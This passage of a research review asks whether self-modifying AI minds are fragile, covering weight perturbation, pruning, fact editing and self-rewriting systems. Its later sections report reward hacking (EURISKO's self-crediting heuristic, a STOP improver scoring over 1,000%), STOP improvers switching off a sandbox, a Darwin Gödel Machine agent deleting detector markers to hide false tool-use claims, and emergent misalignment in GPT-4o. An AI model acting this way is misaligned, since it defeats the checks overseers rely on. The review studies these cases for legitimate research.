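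A high score on this measure doesn't prove that two networks know the same things, because untrained networks with random weights scored 0.86, higher than trained ones. Later layers also prepare each model's next word, so the models' different vocabularies could account for part of the divergence.

### One narrow function or a wide set of designs

If, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, all highly capable minds come to model the world in the same way, then sound minds would vary little in *function*, meaning what they conclude from given evidence. But many designs can compute the same function. Bubble sort and quicksort both put a list in order, yet they share almost no steps. Even within one architecture, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's answers unchanged, so a layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2567 equivalent orderings.

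A mind that modifies itself changes its design, so the variety of designs matters more to the fragility argument than the variety of functions. The evidence is fairly clear that sound designs are not all minor variations on the human brain. Brains with and without a neocortex support flexible behavior, and neural networks can answer questions on many subjects whether or not they rely heavily on attention.

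It is much less clear how large a share of the design space minds that reason well take up. Evolution and engineers both keep designs that work and discard the rest, so the surviving designs don't show how many failures lie between them. Crows reason well with brains built differently from a chimpanzee's, but that doesn't show that a chimpanzee's brain tolerates small changes. Both designs could be brittle, and there might be no safe series of small steps from one to the other.

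### Three arguments for specialized parts

Several theorists have argued that general intelligence needs particular parts in a particular arrangement. If so, designs with a missing or badly fitted part should perform poorly.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls his version *cognitive synergy*. He thinks a general mind needs several kinds of memory, such as for facts, skills and past events, each with its own way of learning. When one learning process gets stuck, the others help. For example, a logical reasoner facing millions of possible deductions could use memories of similar problems to choose a promising one. The benefits appear only when the processes work together, so a system with most of the parts may achieve very little. Goertzel uses this to explain why progress towards general AI is hard to measure. The same claim makes his theory hard to test, since any disappointing result could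 mean that a part is still missing.

Language models have turned out differently, since even small ones can do a fair amount. The smallest model that Usama and Chang tested had 1.5 billion weights and solved 55% of their problems, while one 48 times its size solved 80%. Goertzel could reply that a small model is still complete, rather than a large model with a part missing. The hybrids support him to some extent because they show synergy between the parts. A few attention layers made up for what state-space layers do badly, and the combination beat a pure transformer. But the pure state-space models were already good at most tasks, so an incomplete set of parts is far from useless.

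In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky blamed AI's early failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. He described five levels of organization (code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation) and thought a mind needed the right processes at each. He also warned designers against simplifying what evolution had built. The brain's machinery for recognizing faces, for instance, looks like a human peculiarity, but it may also help people become expert at telling other similar things apart.

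This has held up poorly as advice about how to build an AI. A transformer repeats nearly the same layer dozens of times, and engineers train it mainly to predict text, then train it further. Nobody designs its concepts or its methods of deliberation. Models trained on text alone also became good at many subjects, although Yudkowsky considered AI without senses a bad approach. His view may still be right as a description of the finished mind. Evolution is a simple process too, and it produced a complicated brain. Training could likewise fill a uniform set of layers with specialized mechanisms that depend on one another, which would make the mind fragile even though the process that built it was simple.

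John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) that any program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. A program for judging how objects move gains speed by ignoring almost everything else, so it is useless for reading faces. Tooby concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that adding more neurons or transistors would not produce it. A mind becomes more general by combining many "idiot savants" with some way of knowing when to trust each one.

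Current general-purpose models are strong evidence against this prediction. The same model can write software, prove theorems and explain a contract, and much of the improvement since 2015 came from adding the kind of undifferentiated computing power that Tooby dismissed. Training a model on one subject can also make it better at another. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues found that including code in a model's training text improved its reasoning in ordinary language by about 8%.

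Tooby's law describes the parts of a mind better than the whole. A state-space layer gains speed but is worse at exact recall, and LLaDA was better than GPT-4o at recalling a poem backwards but worse at recalling it forwards. Many large models contain groups of weights called "experts" and use only a few of them for each word. When the French company Mistral examined the experts in one of its models in 2024, it found no clear division of labor by subject, which makes them less like Tooby's collection of savants than they sound.

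Tooby's essay also contains an argument against the fragility claim. He thought evolution had tried only a tiny and unusual subset of possible programs, and that engineers would find an unlimited supply of others that work on different principles. He expected each to be brilliant at some things and foolish at others, so he was predicting a wide variety of useful minds rather than sound ones. A collection of them could still reason well if it had a way to choose the right one for each problem. Damage to one program might then leave the others intact, but damage to the part that chooses between them would be much more serious.

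## What happens when the weights of a trained network are changed

A neural network's weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units it feeds into. Training adjusts these numbers. A large language model has billions of them, and together they store nearly all of its knowledge and abilities.

Researchers can copy a trained network, alter the copy, test it, and start again from the original as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. Networks are therefore the best place to measure tolerance of such changes, although a model's test score is only a rough indicator of sound reasoning.

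### Random noise

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of a language model at once. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and made 1,000 altered copies of each. The noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. Weights in such models are typically a few hundredths in size or less, so most changed by at least a few percent.

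Researchers call a small change of this kind, made to see how a system's performance responds, a *perturbation*. Gan and Isola define the *solution density* as the probability that a random perturbation raises a model's score on some task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the original weights, ε is the noise and s is the score. If m is five percentage points, the solution density is the share of perturbations that raise the score by at least five points. If m is zero, it is the share that do no measurable harm, which is close to tolerance.

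The density rose with model size at every margin tested. In a test with 500 perturbations of each model, none of the altered copies of the smallest model matched the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while 64% of those of the largest model did. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

These figures probably understate how well the largest model tolerates perturbation. If a perturbed copy is exactly as good as the original but gets different questions right, it will score at least as well as the original only about half the time. We would therefore expect a share of 64% if typical noise did no harm or helped slightly, and the other 36% of copies may be no worse than the original. Luck can't explain the smallest model's results on GSM8K, where every copy did worse.

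But a sound reasoner has to be good at many subjects, and a perturbation that helps with one may not help with another. Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order and classifying chemical reactions. They found that the perturbed copies improved on some tasks and got worse on others, and that this specialization was more pronounced in larger models.

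Their measure of specialization is one minus the average correlation between the rankings for different tasks. It is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task doesn't help predict its rank on another. A high value therefore shows that gains on one task don't carry over to others, but it doesn't show that they cause losses there. Even unrelated results are a problem for a mind that needs all its abilities. If a perturbation had an independent 60% chance of avoiding a loss on each of seven tasks, it would have only about a 3% chance of avoiding a loss on all seven, though many of those losses might be tiny.

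Gan and Isola don't know why large models are so tolerant, but they reproduced the specialists in a small network that predicts how a curve will continue. When they trained it on several types of curve, adding random noise to its weights produced copies that were better at a particular type. Adding noise to an untrained network produced nothing useful. A network trained only on straight lines was nearly perfect at them before noise was added.

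### Whether the copies are experts

Gan and Isola also used their finding to develop RandOpt, a method for improving models. It makes thousands of perturbed copies of a model, tests each on 200 practice questions, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. On Countdown, this raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 65% to 85%. They concluded that large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of experts so dense that random guessing will find some.

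Part of the gain from RandOpt was superficial. On GSM8K, 19 percentage points of a smaller model's improvement came from putting answers in the format the test expected, and 12 came from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, achieved most of the same gains without changing any weights. A language model scores every possible next word, and in these experiments it outputs the one with the highest score. For each copy of the model, they added a fixed set of random bonuses and penalties to the scores of particular words. They then selected the best copies and let them vote, as RandOpt does. With 5,000 copies for each method, they found no statistically significant difference between the two methods in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Their method did better in three of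 the remaining six and worse in three.

RandOpt's success is therefore poor evidence for nearby experts. Individual copies were also unimpressive. On Countdown, the best perturbed copy of the OLMo model beat the original by 11 points on the questions that Dufour and colleagues used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. A sample of the selected copies averaged 69.7% on new questions, hardly better than the 69.4% average for randomly chosen copies. Most of the benefit seems to come from letting many slightly different copies vote. Dufour and colleagues accept that there may still be useful structure near a model's weights. They tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion.

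These results are consistent with the network tolerating random changes to its weights. The randomly chosen copies did slightly better than the original, which scored 67.7%, so the noise did no harm on average on this task. But this is only one task, and better formatting could hide a small loss of reasoning ability.

The result also applies only to weak noise. Dufour and colleagues tried to predict which words a perturbed model would choose by assuming that the effect of noise is proportional to its size. They correctly predicted 90% of the changed choices at a noise level of 0.001, but only 25% at 0.006. A model that tolerates the weaker noise may therefore respond quite differently to noise six times as strong.

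### Super weights

Changing a single weight can ruin a model, depending on which weight it is. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Meta's Llama-7B to zero. The model's average score on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and it wrote gibberish. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its score fell from 74% to below 1%. When they instead set 7,000 other very large weights to zero, the average fell only to 69%.

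Yu and colleagues call such a number a *super weight*. The one in Llama-7B is in an early layer, where it amplifies an already large signal into an enormous one. Connections that skip over intermediate steps carry this signal through the rest of the network, where it helps keep down the scores of common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the signal by hand, without the weight, recovered only about 42% of the lost quality, so the weight must do something else too.

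Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. Setting 7,000 of Llama-7B's weights to zero at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting its super weight. Llama-7B therefore tolerates the loss of almost any weight, but the average effect of random changes doesn't reveal the one change that would destroy it.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the known super weights of five models to zero and confirmed that this damages the models. They measured the damage partly by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for the next word. They also used ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25%.

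| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13 → 47,951 | 61% → 27% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 10 → 42,024 | 73% → 61% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9 → 3,543 | 82% → 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8 → too high to measure | 80% → 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7 → too high to measure | 81% → 25% |

OLMo-7B could hardly predict text at all, but its science score fell only somewhat. The science test only required picking the best of four given answers, which is much easier than writing one.

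Subramanian and colleagues also set two of the largest weights to zero in each of five other models. This had no effect, and they concluded that not every language model has super weights. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because the five models could have super weights that it missed. Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for enormous signals, not large weights, and the super weight in Llama-7B isn't the model's largest weight.

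Super weights survive random noise because they are large. The largest weights in OLMo-1B average about 0.2, so noise of 0.001 changes them by about half a percent. Deleting one sets it to zero, which is a much bigger change to that weight, though it leaves every other weight alone.

Models whose weights are divided into "experts" have a similar weakness. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of experts sharply reduces the quality of a model's writing, and that those experts are especially important for mathematics.

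Subramanian and colleagues tested one way a mind might try to improve itself, which is to adjust only its most important weights. They trained the OLMo models on science questions while letting only the largest weights change. Whether they chose 100 weights or 8,192, the models ended up doing no better than guessing, even though their errors on the training questions went down. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B instead raised its score from 61% to 64%, though the researchers tried this only once. Adjusting whole layers in a coordinated way raised it to 69%. The researchers think the largest weights work only in combination with the weights around them, which were held fixed. The result fits well with Yudkowsky's warning about enlarging one part of a brain.

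### Removing layers

Engineers sometimes remove whole layers from a language model to make it faster. They often choose the layers that change their input least, assuming that these matter least. This looked safe in earlier tests, where one method kept up to 85% of a model's accuracy after removing 20 to 30% of its layers.

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that those tests had missed the worst damage. They removed layers from Qwen3-8B, a model that can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, declined gradually. But its score on 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, which can require thousands of words of reasoning, collapsed after they removed one layer and was close to zero by the time they had removed 10%.

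The same paper also reports less dramatic results. Wang and colleagues varied how much reasoning models were allowed, and Qwen3-8B with one layer removed still did better when allowed more. It lost that benefit once two or three layers were removed. Another model, s1.1-7B, lost much of the benefit after only one removal.

The damaged models often repeated themselves. On one problem, s1.1-7B correctly found that the prime number it needed was 17, then repeated "Therefore, 17 divides 83521-17" until it ran out of space. On another, it kept writing "But wait" and rechecking cases it had already ruled out. Rechecking helps an intact model correct its mistakes, but here it prevented the model from finishing. Further training on up to 10,000 worked examples helped the models that had lost two or three layers, but they still performed far worse than the original. Wang and colleagues don't rule out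 that retraining on a much larger scale would work.

Long reasoning may fail first simply because it has more steps. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes a 100-step chain without an error about 90% of the time. If removing a layer lowers the per-step rate to 99%, the model completes only about 37% of such chains, though its accuracy on one-step questions barely changes.

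Removing a layer can also damage the individual steps. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models and gave one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, 200 sums such as (7 + 5) – 6. Without certain layers near the middle, it often got even these sums wrong. They checked only the first thing the model wrote, so earlier mistakes in its answer could not have caused these errors. Removing other layers caused a model to make mistakes with parentheses when it wrote code. But removing some layers made almost no difference, and most of the removals hardly affected how well the models summarized news articles.

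Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of the layers at once, then tried to repair the damage by training each shortened model on answers the original had written. Llama regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write an answer. Training specifically on GSM8K problems raised Llama's score on that test from 1% to 52% (originally 79%), Qwen's from 2% to 65% (originally 89%), and Mistral's to only 11% (originally 46%).

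### Whether reasoning fails before recall

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, seem to contradict these results. They removed weights, layers and other parts from ten models and fitted a formula to the scores that remained:

score after removal = original score × P₀ × (1 – r)^α

In the formula, r is the fraction of the model removed, and a higher α means a faster decline. They found α was 0.22 for reasoning and 2.42 for answering questions. With their values for P₀, removing half of a model leaves 82% of its reasoning score and 27% of its question-answering score. They concluded that reasoning is the more robust ability.

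But the reasoning tests were multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense and school science. Two of the five tests offer two options and the others usually offer four, so guessing scores about 35% on average. A Llama model that scored 64% before the removal would still keep 55% of its score if it only guessed. The formula predicts that a model will keep 57% after nine tenths of it is removed, so the formula may describe a gradual decline towards guessing. The question-answering test requires a written answer about a passage the model has just read, so it leaves little room for lucky guesses and doesn't test recall of facts.

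Tian Jin and colleagues posed a better challenge in 2023 by removing individual weights instead of layers. Removing more than about 30% of the weights noticeably impaired recall of facts from training. But after losing 60 to 70%, the models could still use information in the prompt and even learn simple patterns from examples there. Those tasks didn't require long chains of reasoning, so the result is compatible with the finding that long reasoning seems to fail before recall when a model loses layers, but there is no general rule that reasoning fails first.

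### Editing facts

Changes to a network's weights can be precise enough to target a single fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method called ROME, which can make a model write that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It changes the weights of a layer that seems to help retrieve the fact, just enough that the signal representing the Eiffel Tower brings up Rome instead of Paris.

One such edit usually does little harm, but many edits in a row can ruin a model. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues repeatedly applied ROME and a related method, MEMIT, to the same models. The models gradually forgot things, including earlier edits, then suddenly lost most of their abilities. A protein that has used up its spare stability fails in a similar way. Also in 2024, Jia-Chen Gu and colleagues found that edits damaged reasoning and other general skills.

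A single edit with ROME occasionally wrecked a model at once. Gupta and colleagues traced these collapses to the ROME code, which used two slightly different versions of the same quantity in one calculation. The sudden collapses stopped when they made the two versions consistent, which showed that the faulty code had made the models look more fragile than they were.

Newer methods also do much less cumulative damage. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims to change a layer without altering its existing knowledge. The layer multiplies an incoming signal k by a table of weights W. An edit adds a change Δ to that table, so the layer's output becomes (W + Δ)k. AlphaEdit collects the signals for a large sample of facts that the model should keep, and allows only changes for which Δk is practically zero for all of those signals, so the layer's outputs for them stay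 almost the same. After 3,000 edits, a Llama 3 model kept about 98% of its performance on general language tests. With older methods, its scores had fallen almost to zero by 2,000 edits.

A model can keep its general ability after an edit and still hold beliefs that don't fit together. If an edit adds a son to someone's family, for example, the model's answers about the boy's siblings should change too. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that editing methods often failed to produce such consequences. Edits may also succeed less often than they seem to. Wanli Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that success rates fell from about 96% to 38.5% when models had to answer questions in the ordinary way, because the usual tests had supplied parts of the correct answer.

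### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on many unrelated ones. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as writing that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

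In another version of the training data, the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on that version remained well behaved, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. GPT-4o seems to have learned to act like someone who would secretly harm a user, not just to write bad code.

This is mainly a change in goals or character, so it belongs with the fragility of values rather than of reasoning. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced models that gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time but were coherent 99% of the time. Coherence is a low standard, but these models were clearly not broken in the way that Llama-7B was without its super weight.

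The result is still a warning for a mind that modifies how it reasons, because changing one kind of reasoning could have equally unexpected effects elsewhere. A test of coding skill would not have revealed that GPT-4o now gave malicious advice. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to realign a misaligned model, but they knew what had gone wrong and still had sound examples to train it on.

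### Blind, tested and understood changes

The experiments with noise offer only limited reassurance to a mind that changes itself blindly, because random changes add up. If each change adds independent noise, the total grows with the square root of the number of changes, so 36 changes of 0.001 each amount to noise of 0.006. At that level, Dufour and colleagues could no longer predict most of the effects from weak noise. The mind would also gain very little, because a randomly altered copy is hardly better than the original on new questions.

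Testing each change helps, but the more changes a mind tries, the more likely it is to pick one that scored well by luck. A model that gets about two thirds of its answers right can easily score three percentage points too high or too low on 200 questions by chance. The luckiest of several thousand equally good copies could then be about 10 points ahead. This is probably why the best OLMo copy's lead of 11 points shrank to 2.4. A mind can avoid most of this error by retesting its chosen change on new questions.

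The engineers who removed layers tested recall with multiple-choice questions, but the damage was to long reasoning, so more questions of the same kind would not have revealed it. A mind that tests its own changes needs to include its hardest and longest tasks, and to write out full answers instead of picking from a list.

Understanding even one thing about a network can make a large change much safer. Engineers routinely round every weight in a model to save memory, often leaving only 16 possible values for each group of weights. If one weight in a group is far larger than the rest, the 16 values must cover such a wide range that the ordinary weights lose most of their precision. If engineers shrink the large weight to narrow the range, they may destroy a super weight. Yu and colleagues set the super weight aside, rounded the others and then put it back. This let them use much larger groups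 without ruining the model, although they didn't know what most of the other weights were for.

A change can also succeed when the explanation that guided it is wrong. Meng and colleagues chose which layer ROME should edit by locating where the model seemed to store its facts. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that this location was a poor guide to the best layer to edit, and that editing often worked well in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. ROME's success therefore did not show that its designers understood how the model stored facts. A mind that relied on the same explanation to plan a larger change to its memory could easily make a mistake.

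## AI systems that rewrite themselves

In the experiments on trained networks, people or chance decided what to change. A program that chooses its own changes is closer to the mind that the fragility argument describes. Computer scientists have been building such programs since the 1970s.

### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, wrote two of the best-known early examples of AI systems that rewrite themselves. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) describes one of them, AM, which started with about a hundred simple concepts from set theory and 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for finding and judging new concepts. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar ideas, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

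AM defined each concept by a short LISP program that tests whether something is an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checks that something is a set whose members are all sets. AM could generalize this concept by replacing "set" with "list", which gives a test for lists of lists. It then looked for examples of the new concept, and kept working on it if its heuristics rated the results as interesting. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes a heuristic that defines a new concept when some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another. AM reached the prime numbers this way. It later restricted addition to primes and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

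Lenat's program AM could add concepts but not heuristics, and its heuristics worked less well as its concepts became more complicated. His next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same form as concepts so that they could operate on one another. One heuristic was to generalize anything that had often succeeded. When EURISKO applied this to another heuristic, H12, it changed the "and" that joined several tests in H12's opening condition to "or". The new version's condition was met much more often, but the heuristic was never really relevant. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* (1983) reports that this rule became permanent.

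Another new heuristic, H59, soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat was excited until he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. He found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because the heuristics could rewrite any part of the program, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of EURISKO could not modify. EURISKO also produced a heuristic for removing all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This fault was corrected without Lenat's help, because the heuristic was itself machine-made and was among the first removed.

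EURISKO's most famous success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program tested its designs in simulated battles, won a national tournament in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. But Lenat helped by reviewing its work about every 12 hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit.

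EURISKO did much worse when it edited the code it ran on. Lenat had hoped it would improve the part that decides what to work on next, but he reports that its edits there "always resulted in bugs". It also tried replacing EQUAL, a LISP function that checks whether two things have the same contents, with EQ, which is faster but checks whether they are the same object. A few of these replacements were improvements, but most caused bugs.

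### Why AM did better with mathematics than with heuristics

Lenat came to think AM had been lucky to work on mathematics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) attributes AM's success to a close fit between LISP and mathematics. LISP has mathematical roots, and many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two to write in it, so a small change to one definition often produced another meaningful one. Heuristics did not fit LISP as closely. Many had parts more than a page long, and small changes to them almost always produced useless rules or worse. AM had run into the same problem as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

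Lenat's remedy was to break each heuristic into many small labeled parts, such as one for deciding whether it was relevant and another for defining new concepts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics. A toy calculation shows why length matters. If a changed line has a 95% chance of fitting with each of the other lines in its piece, it will fit with all of them about 90% of the time in a three-line piece, but only about 5% of the time in a 60-line piece.

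Most of EURISKO's proposals were not useful. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and Lenat agreed after inspecting them. Only 11 were valuable new heuristics. When it designed computer chips, about one plausible device in 500 was interesting.

The way a program is written therefore affects how well it tolerates small changes, as it did for the C++ and OCaml versions of quicksort. Lenat, however, was counting useful changes, a stricter standard than tolerance. He wrote of large programs that "any sort of random perturbation is likely to produce an error". Schulte and colleagues later found that a quarter or more of random edits did no harm, but a harmless edit that achieves nothing would not have helped EURISKO. Lenat's remedy also suggests that a self-modifying mind could first reorganize itself into small labeled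 parts without changing what it does. That would bring it closer to the modular AI that Yudkowsky exempted from his argument.

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT who tried to rebuild EURISKO, accepted this diagnosis but thought it incomplete. In an earlier paper, also called *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) argues that such a program must also produce concepts in a form it can develop further. The heuristic that led AM to numbers could recognize only a few fixed patterns in lists, and the numbers it produced contained none of them. The heuristic therefore worked only once, and AM, though not broken, lost the use of one of its most productive methods.

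Nearly all of these results come from Lenat's own reports, and the programs were missing for decades. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame recounts how a programmer found the source code in a public archive in November 2023. A copy of EURISKO posted by seveno4 runs again.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Newer systems use a language model to propose changes, so the changes are far less random than swapping "and" for "or". Most of these systems change the *scaffold*, the ordinary program that controls how the model is prompted and how its output is used, and leave the model's weights unchanged.

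In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short scaffold they called an improver. The improver takes a program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each version by how well it improved programs for a puzzle about strings of ten bits. In the puzzle, a program has to predict the labels of new strings. Each label depends on whether certain hidden positions in the string contain an odd number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong.

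The average score rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more, even though GPT-3.5 had started with a slightly higher score than GPT-4.

GPT-3.5 usually had sensible ideas but implemented them poorly. Some of the improvers it wrote made random replacements in each line of a program. Short puzzle solutions often survived this, but the improver's own code was longer and suffered more damage. Other improvers returned the program unchanged. If most of the alternatives did harm, such an improver could score best, and improvement stopped. Mixtral mostly made small, harmless changes, such as better documentation, so its scores fell more slowly.

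STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad version, once adopted, produces the next one. This is a small-scale example of the fragility argument's third step, and it shows why the same procedure can help a strong model and harm a weak one. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so GPT-3.5's failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The researchers also took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced and tried it on five new tasks. It beat the original on all of them. The score rose from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT, a type of logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about placing facilities. Because they had picked a version that did well, a typical one would probably gain less.

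Like H59, some versions got good scores without doing good work. One returned its predictions in a format the scoring program wasn't written to handle, and received an accuracy of more than 1,000%. The researchers also generated 10,000 improvers with GPT-4 to see how often they would switch off a sandbox, a restriction meant to keep the code from doing damage. Forty-two did, typically with a comment that this was more efficient. When the researchers added a warning against it, the number was 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

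### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Goedel Machines*, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system starts with one coding agent, made of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

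In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent studies records of its earlier attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The copy then tries ten tasks. A copy that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Better copies try up to 190 more tasks. The system is more likely to pick high-scoring agents with few working descendants, but any agent in the archive can be picked.

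On SWE-bench, a test made from real problems in open-source software, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the helpful changes were practical. For example, the agents began to replace specific text instead of rewriting a whole file, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best answer.

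Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from the 50 tasks they used during the search.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not given |
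| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Even in the full system, nearly half of the new agents lost the basic ability to edit code. A capable language model was trying to improve these programs, yet it did only moderately better than the random edits to ordinary software. However, the model was adding features, which changes much more code than deleting or swapping one piece, as the random edits did. Not all of the surviving agents were improvements, because the archive accepts any copy that still works.

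About half of the new agents worked in the full system, where changed agents made the next changes, compared with about a third when the original agent made every change. The fragility argument implies the opposite, that a mind that has changed itself will be worse at making the next change. The archive seems to explain the result, because successful agents were more likely to become parents. Without the archive, changed agents still made the changes, but each built on the latest version that could still edit code, however mediocre. Only a third of their attempts worked, and the scores hardly rose.

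A stricter rule of always building on the best agent did better than that, but worse than the full system. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so this rule would have excluded them. A program may therefore reach some good designs most easily by going through worse ones. It can take that route if it keeps the earlier versions and each new one can still make further changes.

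Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps in the table are probably not just luck. The gains depend on the language model. Zhang and colleagues developed the Polyglot agent using o3-mini for the test tasks. When they swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 35.6% and the improved one 36.8%. They count this as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the difference is about three of Polyglot's 225 exercises. The SWE-bench agent transferred much better, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%.

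In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on to find false claims. Much the same problem had occurred with H59 more than forty years earlier.

### Successors that change how they improve

The *Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which Maxime Robeyns and colleagues introduced in April 2025, uses a similar loop. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the best agent so far directs the next change, which one assistant proposes, another codes and a separate final step checks. The agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

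The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues (2025), changes how a self-modifying system chooses which agent to build on. They found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their system rates each agent by the combined results of all its descendants. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, it raised the score from 40% to 56.7%. This suggests that the best-performing version of a mind that edits itself may not be the best one to keep editing.

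Both systems rely on the fact that editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. This doesn't work in other subjects, since getting better at reviewing papers, for example, won't make an agent better at rewriting its code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the agent rewrite both the part of its program that does the task and the part that proposes changes.

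The researchers ran this system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. Its score rose from 0% to 71% at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and from 0.060 to 0.372 at designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. The starting score of 0% is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. But when the researchers did not let the agent rewrite the part that proposes changes, the typical run stayed at 0% on papers and reached only 0.213 on the robot. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that they had adapted to these tasks by hand did almost as well as the new system, and the difference could be due to chance.

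The rewritten part added a lasting memory and a way of tracking its own performance. It also helped with grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, a subject it had not worked on before and in which the original version had made almost no progress. This is probably the best evidence so far that a program can safely rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself.

But the researchers kept the language model and the tests fixed, along with, in the main experiments, the rule for picking which agent to modify. These parts do the same job as Lenat's protected code. If a rewrite goes badly, they can still detect the problem and restore an earlier version, a protection that a mind would not have if it rewrote all of its judgment at once.

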